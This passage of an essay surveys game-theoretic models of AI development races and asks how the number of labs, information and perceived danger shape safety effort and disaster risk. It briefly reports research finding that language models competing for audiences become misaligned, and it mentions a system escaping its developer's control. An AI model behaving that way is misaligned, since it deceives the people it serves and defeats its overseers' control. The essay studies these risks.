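Zvi Mowshowitz answers Alexander's examples one by one in *Moloch Hasn't Won*. Poison doesn't keep turning up in the coffee, most military budgets stay at a reasonable share of the economy, and most communities get most people to do their part. He thinks people despair because they assume that anyone who can sacrifice something to become more competitive must do so. That would be true under perfect competition, which requires many sellers, identical products and free entry. Frontier AI has a handful of sellers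 and enormous entry costs, so its developers should have some room to hold back.

Zvi also suspects that people often sacrifice what they value to show others how committed they are, when the sacrifice itself gains them very little. He says he hasn't yet justified this. If he is right, some of the pressure inside a company comes from its own culture, which its leaders could change without needing rivals to agree.

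Alexander could accept nearly all of these counterexamples, because he too thinks we live in unusually good times. His prediction is about what happens as technology approaches its limits. Zvi agrees that saying "not today" will not work against artificial general intelligence, and Nintil sets superintelligence aside as a problem nobody knows how to solve. All three therefore allow that such a system could bring disaster. The critics' evidence is most useful for the years before it exists, when people are still deciding how to build it.

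### A direction without a size

Competition does push in the direction Alexander describes, and researchers can observe this in particular settings. Batu El and James Zou (2025), whose paper is discussed in Language Log's *Moloch's bargain*, report that language models become misaligned, meaning that they behave in ways people don't want, when they compete for audiences. But this pressure doesn't determine the outcome. *Moloch and the Pareto Optimal Frontier* describes a world in which people can become more competitive and get more of what they value at the same time, until they reach a frontier where more of one means less of the other. A commenter points out that nothing in this picture determines which way they will move from there. It is also unclear whether AI developers have reached such a frontier on safety, since a more reliable model can be both safer and easier to sell.

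The essay is weakest on quantities. Formal race models quantify how much a competitor gains by cutting safety and how much danger that adds, but Alexander mostly leaves such figures out. In the fish farm example, where he does give figures, a small change matters a great deal. If each farm's waste cost every farm 31 cents a month instead of $1, a farm would still profit by disconnecting its filter, and the pact would fall apart in the same way. But with every filter off, the farms would earn $690 each instead of $700, so each would lose $10 a month rather than $700. A single filter would be worth about $310 a month to the other farms combined, down from $999.

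## Does safety effort fall as the number of developers grows?

In most formal models of an AI race, safety effort falls and the chance of disaster rises as more developers join. But even the best-known model has a case in which five teams are safer than two, and in another model the danger is greatest with two competitors. Whether the usual result applies to real AI companies depends on how much they gain from a little extra speed and who bears the losses when something goes wrong.

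### A race in which only the winner's safety matters

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that later researchers have extended in several ways. The paper first appeared as a report of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and was published in a journal in 2016.

In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. This risk depends only on the winner's safety level, because the other teams never finish.

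The larger µ is, the more ability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 point to a team's score. If µ is 10, that seldom makes up for a gap in ability, but if µ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any team that takes them all.

A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a successful AI, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

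If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the teams have no reason to choose differently from one another. They all pick the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this case, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

To find s, consider one team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

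- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team, and letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ.
- With probability 1/n, the team would have won anyway, and it is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

In a Nash equilibrium, the two amounts must be equal: εse/µ = ε/n. Solving for s gives s = µ/(en), and the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, the teams choose total safety and the risk is zero.

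With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%, and with ten teams it is 90%.

In this model, each added rival reduces the harm a team can expect from its own carelessness, because the team suffers that harm only if it wins, and it wins less often against more rivals. Cutting corners still raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, however many rivals there are.

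Lower enmity also reduces the risk. If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk falls from 80% to 60% with five teams and from 50% to zero with two. Merging five fully hostile teams into two would lower the risk from 80% to 50%. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging mergers, building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

### What the teams know about each other

The results change if each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Its chance of winning is then (x/µ)^(n−1), the probability that every rival is weaker. Repeating the calculation gives a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), or total safety if x is at least en − e + 1. A strong team is careful because it expects to win and would bear the consequences of its own recklessness, while a weak team takes more risks. The most capable team still wins every time, because its advantage in ability is larger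 than the disadvantage of its extra precautions.

The overall risk is 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when µ is smaller than en − e + 1. Otherwise it is (en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)µ^n).

If every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters. When the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Overtaking would be worth almost s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, up to the maximum of 1. With full enmity (e = 1) and a gap of 0.3, the leader runs a 70% risk of disaster.

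Adding teams tends to narrow the gap between the top two. The average gap is µ/(n + 1), which is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. When µ is no larger than e, the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). When µ is larger, the formula also adds (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n) to account for cases in which the leader is far enough ahead to be completely safe.

These formulas give the following risks of disaster.

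| Importance of capability and enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 22% |

Information about capability usually raises the risk, which is always lowest when developers know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Knowing both is riskier than knowing only their own in the last two rows, where capability matters a lot, and safer in the middle two.

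In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager showed that this finding depends on the best score always winning. They added luck to a two-country version of the model, so that the weaker side sometimes wins. Countries that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they find they are close. In this version, public information is riskier than private information only when small leads decide the race. The paper quotes Albert Einstein as an example of how not knowing a rival's progress can drive a race. He said after the war that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail.

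In the 2013 model, each team picks a safety level once and keeps it until someone finishes. A contributor to *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, questions this assumption. A real lab might spend far more on safety if learning about its own progress led its leaders to believe that their current work could be catastrophic.

### When five teams are safer than two

The last two rows of the table show an exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. When each team knows only its own capability, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%.

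The average safety level across all teams falls from 0.85 with two teams to 0.70 with five. With two teams, any team whose capability is 1.5 or more takes full precautions. With five, that threshold rises to 3, and a team at 1.5 takes only half the precautions it could.

The risk falls anyway because a disaster can happen only if the winning team is below the threshold. The most capable team wins, so every team must be below it. The probability of that is 0.3², or 9%, for two teams and 0.6^5, or 7.8%, for five, even though each of the five is twice as likely to be below the threshold. The best of five weak teams is also usually not far below 3, so it skips only a few precautions. Such a winner causes a disaster one time in six on average, compared with one time in three when there are two teams. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a disaster risk of 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

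In this example, the risk is lowest with four teams, at about 1.25%. It rises to 4.8% with eight teams and 17% with ten, because by then even a strong team has reason to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues thought dividing teams could help only in very specific situations, and only if the separated teams couldn't remember each other's capabilities.

So a change in the number of developers can lower both safety effort and risk, or raise both. If AI companies grow less careful as rivals appear, that alone does not show that a disaster has become more likely.

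### Why two can be the worst number

Polborn (2025) gives a more direct counterexample in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In the model, each player chooses how loosely to restrain its own technology. Looser restraints make the technology more powerful, but if any player loosens them past an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The least careful player therefore determines everyone's risk. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, which the player with the more powerful technology is more likely to win.

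In equilibrium all players are equally reckless, even if some want the prize much more than others. Being more careful than the least careful player reduces a player's chance of winning without making anyone safer. The player that values winning most determines how reckless they all are.

Polborn found that a single developer would be more careful than several, but that adding competitors beyond two makes the players less reckless. When players are evenly matched, loosening the restraints a little raises a player's chance of winning in proportion to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. That fraction is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five, so a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are more players. The harm from a catastrophe hardly changes, because the player that loosens its restraints most causes it whether or not that player would have won.

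This is the opposite of what happens in the 2013 model when teams know nothing, where an extra team reduces the downside of cutting corners without changing the reward. In Polborn's model, an extra player reduces the reward and leaves the downside nearly the same.

In Polborn's equations, two is the worst number of players as long as a player values winning less than it fears the catastrophe. If winning matters more, a third competitor adds to the pressure. Complete recklessness is an equilibrium whatever the number of players, because holding back alone is pointless once another player has dropped every restraint. Polborn assumes that players can avoid that outcome when a more careful equilibrium exists.

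### Racing when winning has a negative expected value

A year later, Polborn co-authored a model with the more familiar conclusion. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), firms divide scarce resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety lowers the risk that AGI brings doom. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

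They also find that a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the risk is so high that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway.

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI leads to disaster 60% of the time, whoever builds it. A firm that builds it first gains 100 if all goes well and loses 100 in a disaster, so its expected payoff is 40 − 60 = −20. If nobody builds it, the firm gets 0. But if a rival builds it first, the firm gains nothing when all goes well and still loses 100 in a disaster, so its expected payoff is −60. A firm that is sure a rival will go ahead would therefore rather build AGI first, and expect −20, than let the rival do so and expect −60. Dziuda said in an article by the authors' policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit the firms whether they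 took part or not, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

A chief executive in this position could sincerely warn that AI is likely to end badly and still spend billions building it. Bueno de Mesquita added that such a firm might also want rules for the whole industry, because common limits would relieve the pressure to keep up. This is one possible explanation for why some executives called for a slowdown in 2026 while their companies kept developing AI.

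The critical number also matters for policy on computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because some of the extra resources go to safety. Above the critical number, extra resources increase the danger. Taxing or rationing chips could therefore make AGI less safe when there are few firms and safer when there are many. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that mergers could help in some circumstances, as could a cautious public project that competed with the private firms.

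The two models Polborn worked on are compatible because they make different assumptions. In the 2025 model, restraint's only downside is that it weakens a firm's competitive position, and firms don't have to divide a limited supply of chips. In the 2026 model, having more firms means splitting the industry's resources among them. To know which model is closer to the truth, we would need to know whether a new AI company draws chips and researchers away from existing ones or brings new resources with it.

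### Launching too early, or waiting for a rival

Competition can also make firms too slow to launch. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that each decide when to release a finished AI product. A firm can launch now, or test the product privately and launch in the next period if the test finds nothing wrong. The first to launch keeps more than half the market if its product proves safe. A firm that launches an unsafe product pays for part of the resulting harm.

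In one example, private testing would reveal every unsafe product. A firm with the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe product and loses 4.5 from an unsafe one, and each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe. Launching without testing therefore has an expected first-period payoff of 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so the two firms would do best to wait. The risks are partly linked, with both products safe 72% of the time, and both periods count equally. Each firm's expected payoff is 0.44 if both wait and 0.39 if both launch immediately.

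What they do depends on how much of the market the first mover keeps.

- If it keeps 70%, a firm that launches alone earns 0.48, and the one left behind earns 0.30. Launching at once is better whatever the rival does, so both launch.
- If it keeps 60%, launching alone earns 0.41 and being left behind earns 0.37. Each firm would rather wait if the other waits and launch if the other launches. They could settle on either outcome, and Choi and colleagues attribute the early launch to fear of missing out.
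- If it keeps 55%, both wait.

A firm is more tempted to launch early the more alike the two products are. If one product is safe, the other probably is too, so a firm that waits is more likely to face an established rival.

Firms can also wait too long to launch when private tests are weak. If the two products have the same flaws, each firm can learn whether its own is safe by watching what happens to its rival's. Each would like the other to go first, so one or both may hold back even though the firms would earn more in total if both launched. As the products become riskier, the firms go from launching too early to waiting too long, and eventually neither would launch early even if they cooperated.

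Waiting makes sense only if firms can survive a failure. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period and that the harm then stops. This is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it would not apply to a system that escaped its developer's control. In that case, the rival might not get the chance to use what it had learned.

### Two, three, four and five labs

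In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how each additional lab changes the risk in a detailed scenario. The scenario covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A lab can therefore be more careful only by going more slowly.

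A lab that slows down knows more about safety when it reaches each new level of capability, because safety knowledge builds up over time. But it also spends longer at each level, exposed to that level's dangers. In Gan's main scenario, the extra knowledge matters more, so delay reduces the risk. If safety research taught the labs nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure.

The danger is a hazard rate, the monthly rate at which a disaster occurs given that none has occurred yet. Part of it comes from using powerful models, and part from training stronger ones whose properties nobody knows. A disaster at any lab eliminates what all the labs stood to gain.

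The labs also compete for a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. With three labs, one that is a year ahead of the other two wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

Gan calculates the smallest reduction in hazard for which a lab would accept another month of delay. For a racing lab, this minimum is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, κ is how strongly the contest rewards an earlier arrival, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three labs, it is about 8.3% a month. Of this, 0.75 points come from discounting and from each lab counting only its own third of the hazard, and the other 7.5 come from the contest. If a common rule set one pace for all the labs to maximise their joint profit, a month's delay would be worthwhile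 for a reduction of only 0.25%, because delaying everyone equally wouldn't cause any lab to lose the prize.

The minimum is 5.0% with two labs and 10.6% with four, so labs become harder to slow down as their number grows.

| Labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
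| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The third lab adds 22 percentage points of risk and the fourth adds 6. The fifth adds none, but only because in a four-lab race the labs already spend everything on research except the 5% reserved for safety.

These inputs are scenario assumptions, not estimates. Gan took the three companies, the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and adjusted the strength of the contest until three labs would choose to spend 50% on research. Gan therefore built the middle row into the model, which produces only the differences between that row and the others. Those differences also depend on the inputs. If a head start were half as valuable, three labs would carry a 49% risk, slightly less than two labs do in the table.

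The benefit of a common rule also depends on the probability of catastrophe at full speed. Gan repeated the three-lab calculation with that probability set at 25% instead of 75%. The labs still raced without the rule, but the rule lowered the risk by only 21 percentage points, to 3.8%, compared with 69 points in the original calculation.

The table also assumes that the total hazard at a given pace stays the same however many labs there are, so each new lab shrinks the share of it that the others count as their own, from a half to a third to a quarter. Gan also tried a version in which every lab adds its own fixed amount of hazard. The reduction a lab demands for a month's delay is then 7.5% with two labs, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Beyond three labs, each one can choose to go more slowly as others join, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what it has at stake.

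But the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because a disaster can start in more places. The opposite happened in the five-team case of the 2013 model, where each team became less careful but the total risk fell.

The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can change pace in response to each other, unlike the labs in Gan's model, and in some circumstances they pause together.

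### Publishing everything

Gan finds one arrangement besides a common rule that would stop the race, however many labs there are. Every lab would publish its capability findings immediately. All the labs would then advance together, so extra research would no longer improve a lab's chance of winning the prize. That research would also speed up the whole industry and make every lab's models more dangerous. Each lab would therefore weigh the full danger against the benefit of arriving sooner, and would slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

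This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information raises the risk, because the kind of information differs. Their teams learn how far ahead or behind their rivals are, which doesn't help anyone catch up, whereas Gan's labs share the discoveries themselves, so nobody is ahead.

Real publication would fall short of this ideal. A lab that released its findings after six months would keep a six-month head start, and any research it kept secret would give it a reason to hurry again. Foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out, could also read the findings. Firms would also have to give up their main commercial advantage, so the arrangement would be about as hard to achieve as the common rule it would replace.

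### The assumptions behind the usual answer

The models in which more developers mean less safety all assume a large prize for coming first. Without that prize, the three labs in Gan's model would spend 0.33% of their computing power on capability research and face a 12% risk instead of 75%. How much a small lead raises the chance of winning matters as much as the size of the prize. Polborn shows that if a slight advantage almost guarantees victory, players will drop all restraint even for a prize that is trivial compared with the catastrophe. Being first is worth much less if customers can easily switch to a better AI model released six months later.

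Some people might refuse any prize on those terms. Polborn quotes Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project. When Compton heard that an atomic bomb might set off the atmosphere or the oceans, he first thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than risk ending humanity. He later settled on a maximum acceptable risk of about three in a million. A race between people who kept to such a limit would be very different from one between Gan's labs.

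For competition to reduce safety effort, developers must also be able to gain speed by cutting safety. In the 2013 model, µ measures how much capability matters relative to cutting corners. Five fully hostile teams that know nothing about their capabilities will choose total safety if µ is 5 or more, because cutting corners gains them so little. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards kinds of AI with a high µ. Nobody has measured µ for real AI development, and it could differ from one precaution to another. Skipping a month of testing before a release saves a month, but abandoning work on making a model follow instructions reliably might save nothing, since customers want that too.

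Labs in Gan's model can also undo much of the benefit of imposed precautions. When every lab must use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the labs put all the rest into capability research, raising its share from 50% to 75%. The risk falls from 75% to 54%, whereas under a common rule the same safety effort would reduce it to 4%. Judging companies by their safety spending would therefore overstate how careful they had become.

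Finally, developers in these models bear only part of the harm they risk causing. If each of Gan's labs counted all the hazard that its own research added, the risk would fall from 75% to 33%, even with the contest for the prize unchanged. Removing the contest has a larger effect in that scenario, but in the one that starts from 25%, Gan finds that the share of the hazard that labs don't count explains more of the racing on average.

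*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents an extreme case of this. If a catastrophe would harm every player equally, the harm cancels out of each player's decision, and they race as if the risk didn't exist, however large it is. The same happens in the earlier example of a firm choosing between −20 and −60. If the disaster caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the firm would face −560 if it won and −600 if its rival did, so it would still race.

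That cancellation requires the danger to be the same whoever wins. This is close to assuming that no developer can change the risk alone, so the cancellation can't be evidence for that claim. If a careful winner would lower the risk from 60% to 50%, a firm that expected to be more careful than its rivals would have an extra reason to win, and a less careful one would have a reason to let someone else go first. These reasons would matter more relative to the prize if the disaster were larger.

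Making firms pay for the harm they cause is the standard remedy for an externality. Choi and colleagues calculate how much of the harm a single developer should have to pay for so that it releases its product at the right time for society. The answer is less than all of it, because the firm doesn't receive all of the benefit either. If consumers gain as much as the firm does from a safe product, the firm should pay for half the damage from an unsafe one. With two competing firms, this liability isn't enough, because the advantage of launching first can still make them hurry. Damages also couldn't be collected after a disaster that destroyed the company or the courts.

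Reducing the number of developers doesn't solve this problem either. Even the common rule in Gan's model maximises only the labs' own gains and leaves out losses to everyone else, so a single developer, or a group that cooperated perfectly, could still go faster than the public would want.

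## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

The AI race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the players think racing is fairly safe. If they think it is more dangerous, it becomes an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. If they think it is more dangerous still, each side does best by holding back whatever the other does. Mutual trust is enough for both sides to hold back in an assurance game, but it doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma.

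### One race at three levels of danger

Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. Winning is worth 1 to a developer, a tie 0.5, losing 0.1 and a disaster 0. If neither races, they tie and there is no disaster. If one races, it wins unless there is a disaster, which has probability q, so its expected payoff is 1 − q and the other developer's is 0.1(1 − q). If both race, they tie unless there is a disaster, which has probability p, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5(1 − p).

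| Risk if one races (q) and if both do (p) | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.30 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% and 80% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.10 | Assurance game |
| 60% and 95% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.025 | Holding back is always best |

When the risks are 20% and 40%, a developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0.30 instead of 0.50. At 60% and 80%, a developer whose rival holds back gets only 0.40 by racing, compared with 0.50 by holding back too. If the rival races, racing is still better, because it yields 0.10 instead of 0.04. Each developer does best by copying the other, so there are two Nash equilibria, one in which both race and one in which both hold back, and both developers prefer the second. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after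 two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

At 60% and 95%, a second racer adds so much danger that a developer would rather lose than race. It would hold back even without an agreement and even with a low opinion of its rival.

In a fourth possible case, the risk is 20% if one developer races and 95% if both do, so each wants to race only if the other doesn't. This is the game of chicken, in which one developer will probably race while the other gives way.

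Insiders who think the danger is very high therefore have the least reason to call the race a prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, someone who thinks racing has a 60% chance of ending in disaster can't consistently say that racing would be the best choice even if every rival stopped.

This conclusion assumes that holding back would remove the danger. Suppose the risk is 80% if both developers race, 60% if one does, and 50% if neither does. The risk stays at 50% because they would still build the same systems, but more slowly. Holding back together is worth 0.25 to each, racing alone is worth 0.40, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. A high estimate of the risk makes the race less like a prisoner's dilemma only if much of the danger comes from racing. For an insider who expects disaster from any superintelligence, however carefully people build it, holding back would have to mean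 not building it at all.

### How bad a disaster is, compared with winning

In the example, a lone racer would gain 0.5 by winning and lose 0.5 in a disaster, so racing alone is worthwhile only if the risk of disaster is below 50%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives the general rule. If a disaster would be k times as bad as winning would be good, both measured against nobody building the technology, racing alone is worthwhile only if the risk is below 1/(k + 1). The cutoff is 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

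The essay replies to two writers who think restraint is hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be very unstable because the incentive to break out would be too great. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that, unlike a nuclear bomb, a superintelligence is "fired" as soon as it is built, so a country that had held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence works only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

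Ash is right that there would be no retaliation, but an assurance game doesn't require it, because the danger of the technology itself deters each side. Ash's 50% cutoff applies only to someone who thinks a disaster would be as bad as winning would be good.

The cutoff also doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because nobody loses if both sides hold back. But fear of losing does change how much a developer needs to trust its rival. When the risks are 60% and 80%, a developer should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance that its rival will. If it values losing at −0.5, which makes defeat worse than disaster, it needs to be more than 75% sure.

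Amodei and Musk put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. If that is the risk from racing, and they think a catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good, they are in an assurance game. The essay treats nine as conservative, since a catastrophe would probably mean extinction. A commenter objected that winning could be as good as a catastrophe would be bad, because the winner might shape the whole future. The commenter added that getting superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of ageing and dying.

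For a company that cares only about profit, the ratio is much lower, because shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. If winning would make it ten times as valuable, shareholders stand to gain nine times its present value and lose only that value, so racing alone pays at any risk below 90%. But the people who run the company would die in an extinction like everyone else, so the same race can be a prisoner's dilemma if only the share price counts and an assurance game for the chief executive.

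### RAND's condition

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma only under certain conditions, although their title includes the phrase "A Prisoner's Dilemma". A country gets payoff A if it builds AGI first and B if it builds it second, and each country loses c if either accelerates. If only one accelerates, the country that keeps to the baseline pace still has a chance x of coming first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and an assurance game if it is less.

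Suppose being first is worth 100 to a country and being second is worth 20, and accelerating alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 80%. Accelerating alone then gains the country 24 on average, before subtracting the shared loss. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if they estimate that loss at less than 24, and in an assurance game if they estimate it at more.

In the model, a country should never hold back while its rival accelerates, because the model assumes that one accelerating country creates all the risk. Joining in then adds no risk and improves the odds of winning. If each racer added to the risk, as in the 60% and 95% example, holding back could be the better choice.

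Abraham and colleagues also study a version with many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does. In the simplest form, each country keeps to one pace until AGI arrives. With the same figures and a shared loss of 10, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 14 in the round when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, holding back is stable as long as it earns about 1.6 more than accelerating alone in each round before then. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 14 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when people think AGI is close. It is also harder if the faster developer earns more from ordinary AI, which may well be true of companies selling chatbots and coding tools.

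A second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts from the prisoner's dilemma. It models the United States and China choosing once between cooperation and hostile policies. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

### Grace's suicide race

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, had been arguing against the arms race comparison for years. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) compares three games, including an ordinary arms race and a "suicide race". In the ordinary arms race, building weapons costs 1 unit, and a side that ends up with more weapons takes 10 units from the other, so each side does better by building, whatever the other does. In the suicide race, everyone loses 10 units if anyone builds, so nobody has a reason to build even if a rival might.

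The third game mixes the two. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses 10, and otherwise the arms race goes on as before. A side that builds alone expects −1, compared with 0 if nobody builds. If its rival builds, a side expects −6 from building too and −10 from not building. Each side should therefore do whatever the other does, as in an assurance game.

With Grace's payoffs, the game is an ordinary arms race if the chance of doom is below 45%, an assurance game from 45% to 90%, and a suicide race above 90%. Grace made up the payoffs and points out that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. A larger loss would lower the 45% cutoff but not the 90% one, because a side whose rival is already building faces the same chance of doom whether or not it builds too.

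Racing can be a mistake even when the risk is low and the rival is already racing. In a more detailed model, Grace gives AI that nobody has aligned with human values a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into speed. If the developer puts everything into safety instead, it gives up its 50% chance of coming first, but half the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival. In this model the developer should still choose safety, because making the likely winner much safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. The result depends heavily on how much of the safety work rivals would use. The simple games above leave out this sharing, so they may overstate the case for racing.

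Grace (2026) also distinguishes what people are doing from what it is in their interest to do. *AI as a Trojan horse race* imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The cities are racing, but that doesn't show that a city gains by having the biggest horse. Developers cite the race to justify imposing risks on other people and giving up on coordination. Grace argues that both justifications require racing to be in the players' interest, and that seeing rivals hurry is not enough to show that it is.

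If racing is against each player's own interest, people may need only good information to avoid it. Grace's example is that the whole world avoids eating sand without a treaty, because hardly anyone would gain by eating it. This applies to AI only if the people in charge agree that AI is dangerous enough to make racing bad for them.

### A rival who sees less danger

Suppose developer A thinks the risk is 60% if one developer races and 80% if both do, while developer B thinks these risks are 20% and 40%. By its own estimate, B is in a prisoner's dilemma and should race whatever A does. A knows this, so it races too, because it expects 0.10 from racing and 0.04 from holding back. If both held back, A would get 0.50. By A's estimate the two are in an assurance game, but A would have little reason to trust a promise from B to hold back, since B thinks it would gain by breaking it.

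A pessimist can therefore have good reason to race because its rival is optimistic. Instead of racing, A could try to convince B that the risks are 60% and 80%. If it succeeded, both would have a reason to hold back. If A thought the risks were 60% and 95%, it should hold back even if B was certain to race.

Estimates of the danger differ widely. Grace reported in *Time* in 2023 that, in a survey of more than 550 AI researchers, nearly half gave at least a 10% chance that the effects of high-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad, while the rest gave a lower chance. Governments may be less worried still. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which could lead them to underestimate the risk of losing control of it. They quote US president Donald Trump's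 slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is about winning and leaves out the danger. They also observe that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so Americans may be misjudging China if they race because they are sure it will.

Two players who agree about the danger may still race if each is afraid of losing. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan explains why the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe, even though investors in investment theory usually delay when a project is very uncertain. In Tan's model, each country tries to move before the other. A Lowy Institute article describes the "suicide region" as a zone in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first.

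That fear explains why a country would race against a rival that is racing, or that it suspects of racing, but it doesn't show that the country would also race against one that had verifiably stopped. The country would do that only if it thought the prize for winning outweighed the danger even with no rival to fear, and a government concerned mainly with its own safety may not think so.

Being behind can encourage a state to race, as optimism can. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, while one that pauses runs none but progresses more slowly. In one possible outcome, called "subversion", the leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, and the state behind races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. The leader's caution can therefore help a more reckless state win. This outcome requires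 the harm from a catastrophe to be great enough to stop the leader but not the laggard. If the harm is greater still, both pause. The paper argues that the perceived harm is rising, but its evidence is mainly open letters and opinion polls, which are a weak guide to what a government would do if it thought it was losing.

### The Manhattan trap

The fear of losing is strongest when the winner could dominate everyone else. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this is also when racing is most dangerous. For the sake of argument, they accept the two assumptions behind calls for the United States to race to superintelligence: that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

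If both are true, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Secrecy could make this worse, because a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to attack. If its spies can steal it, the American lead disappears.

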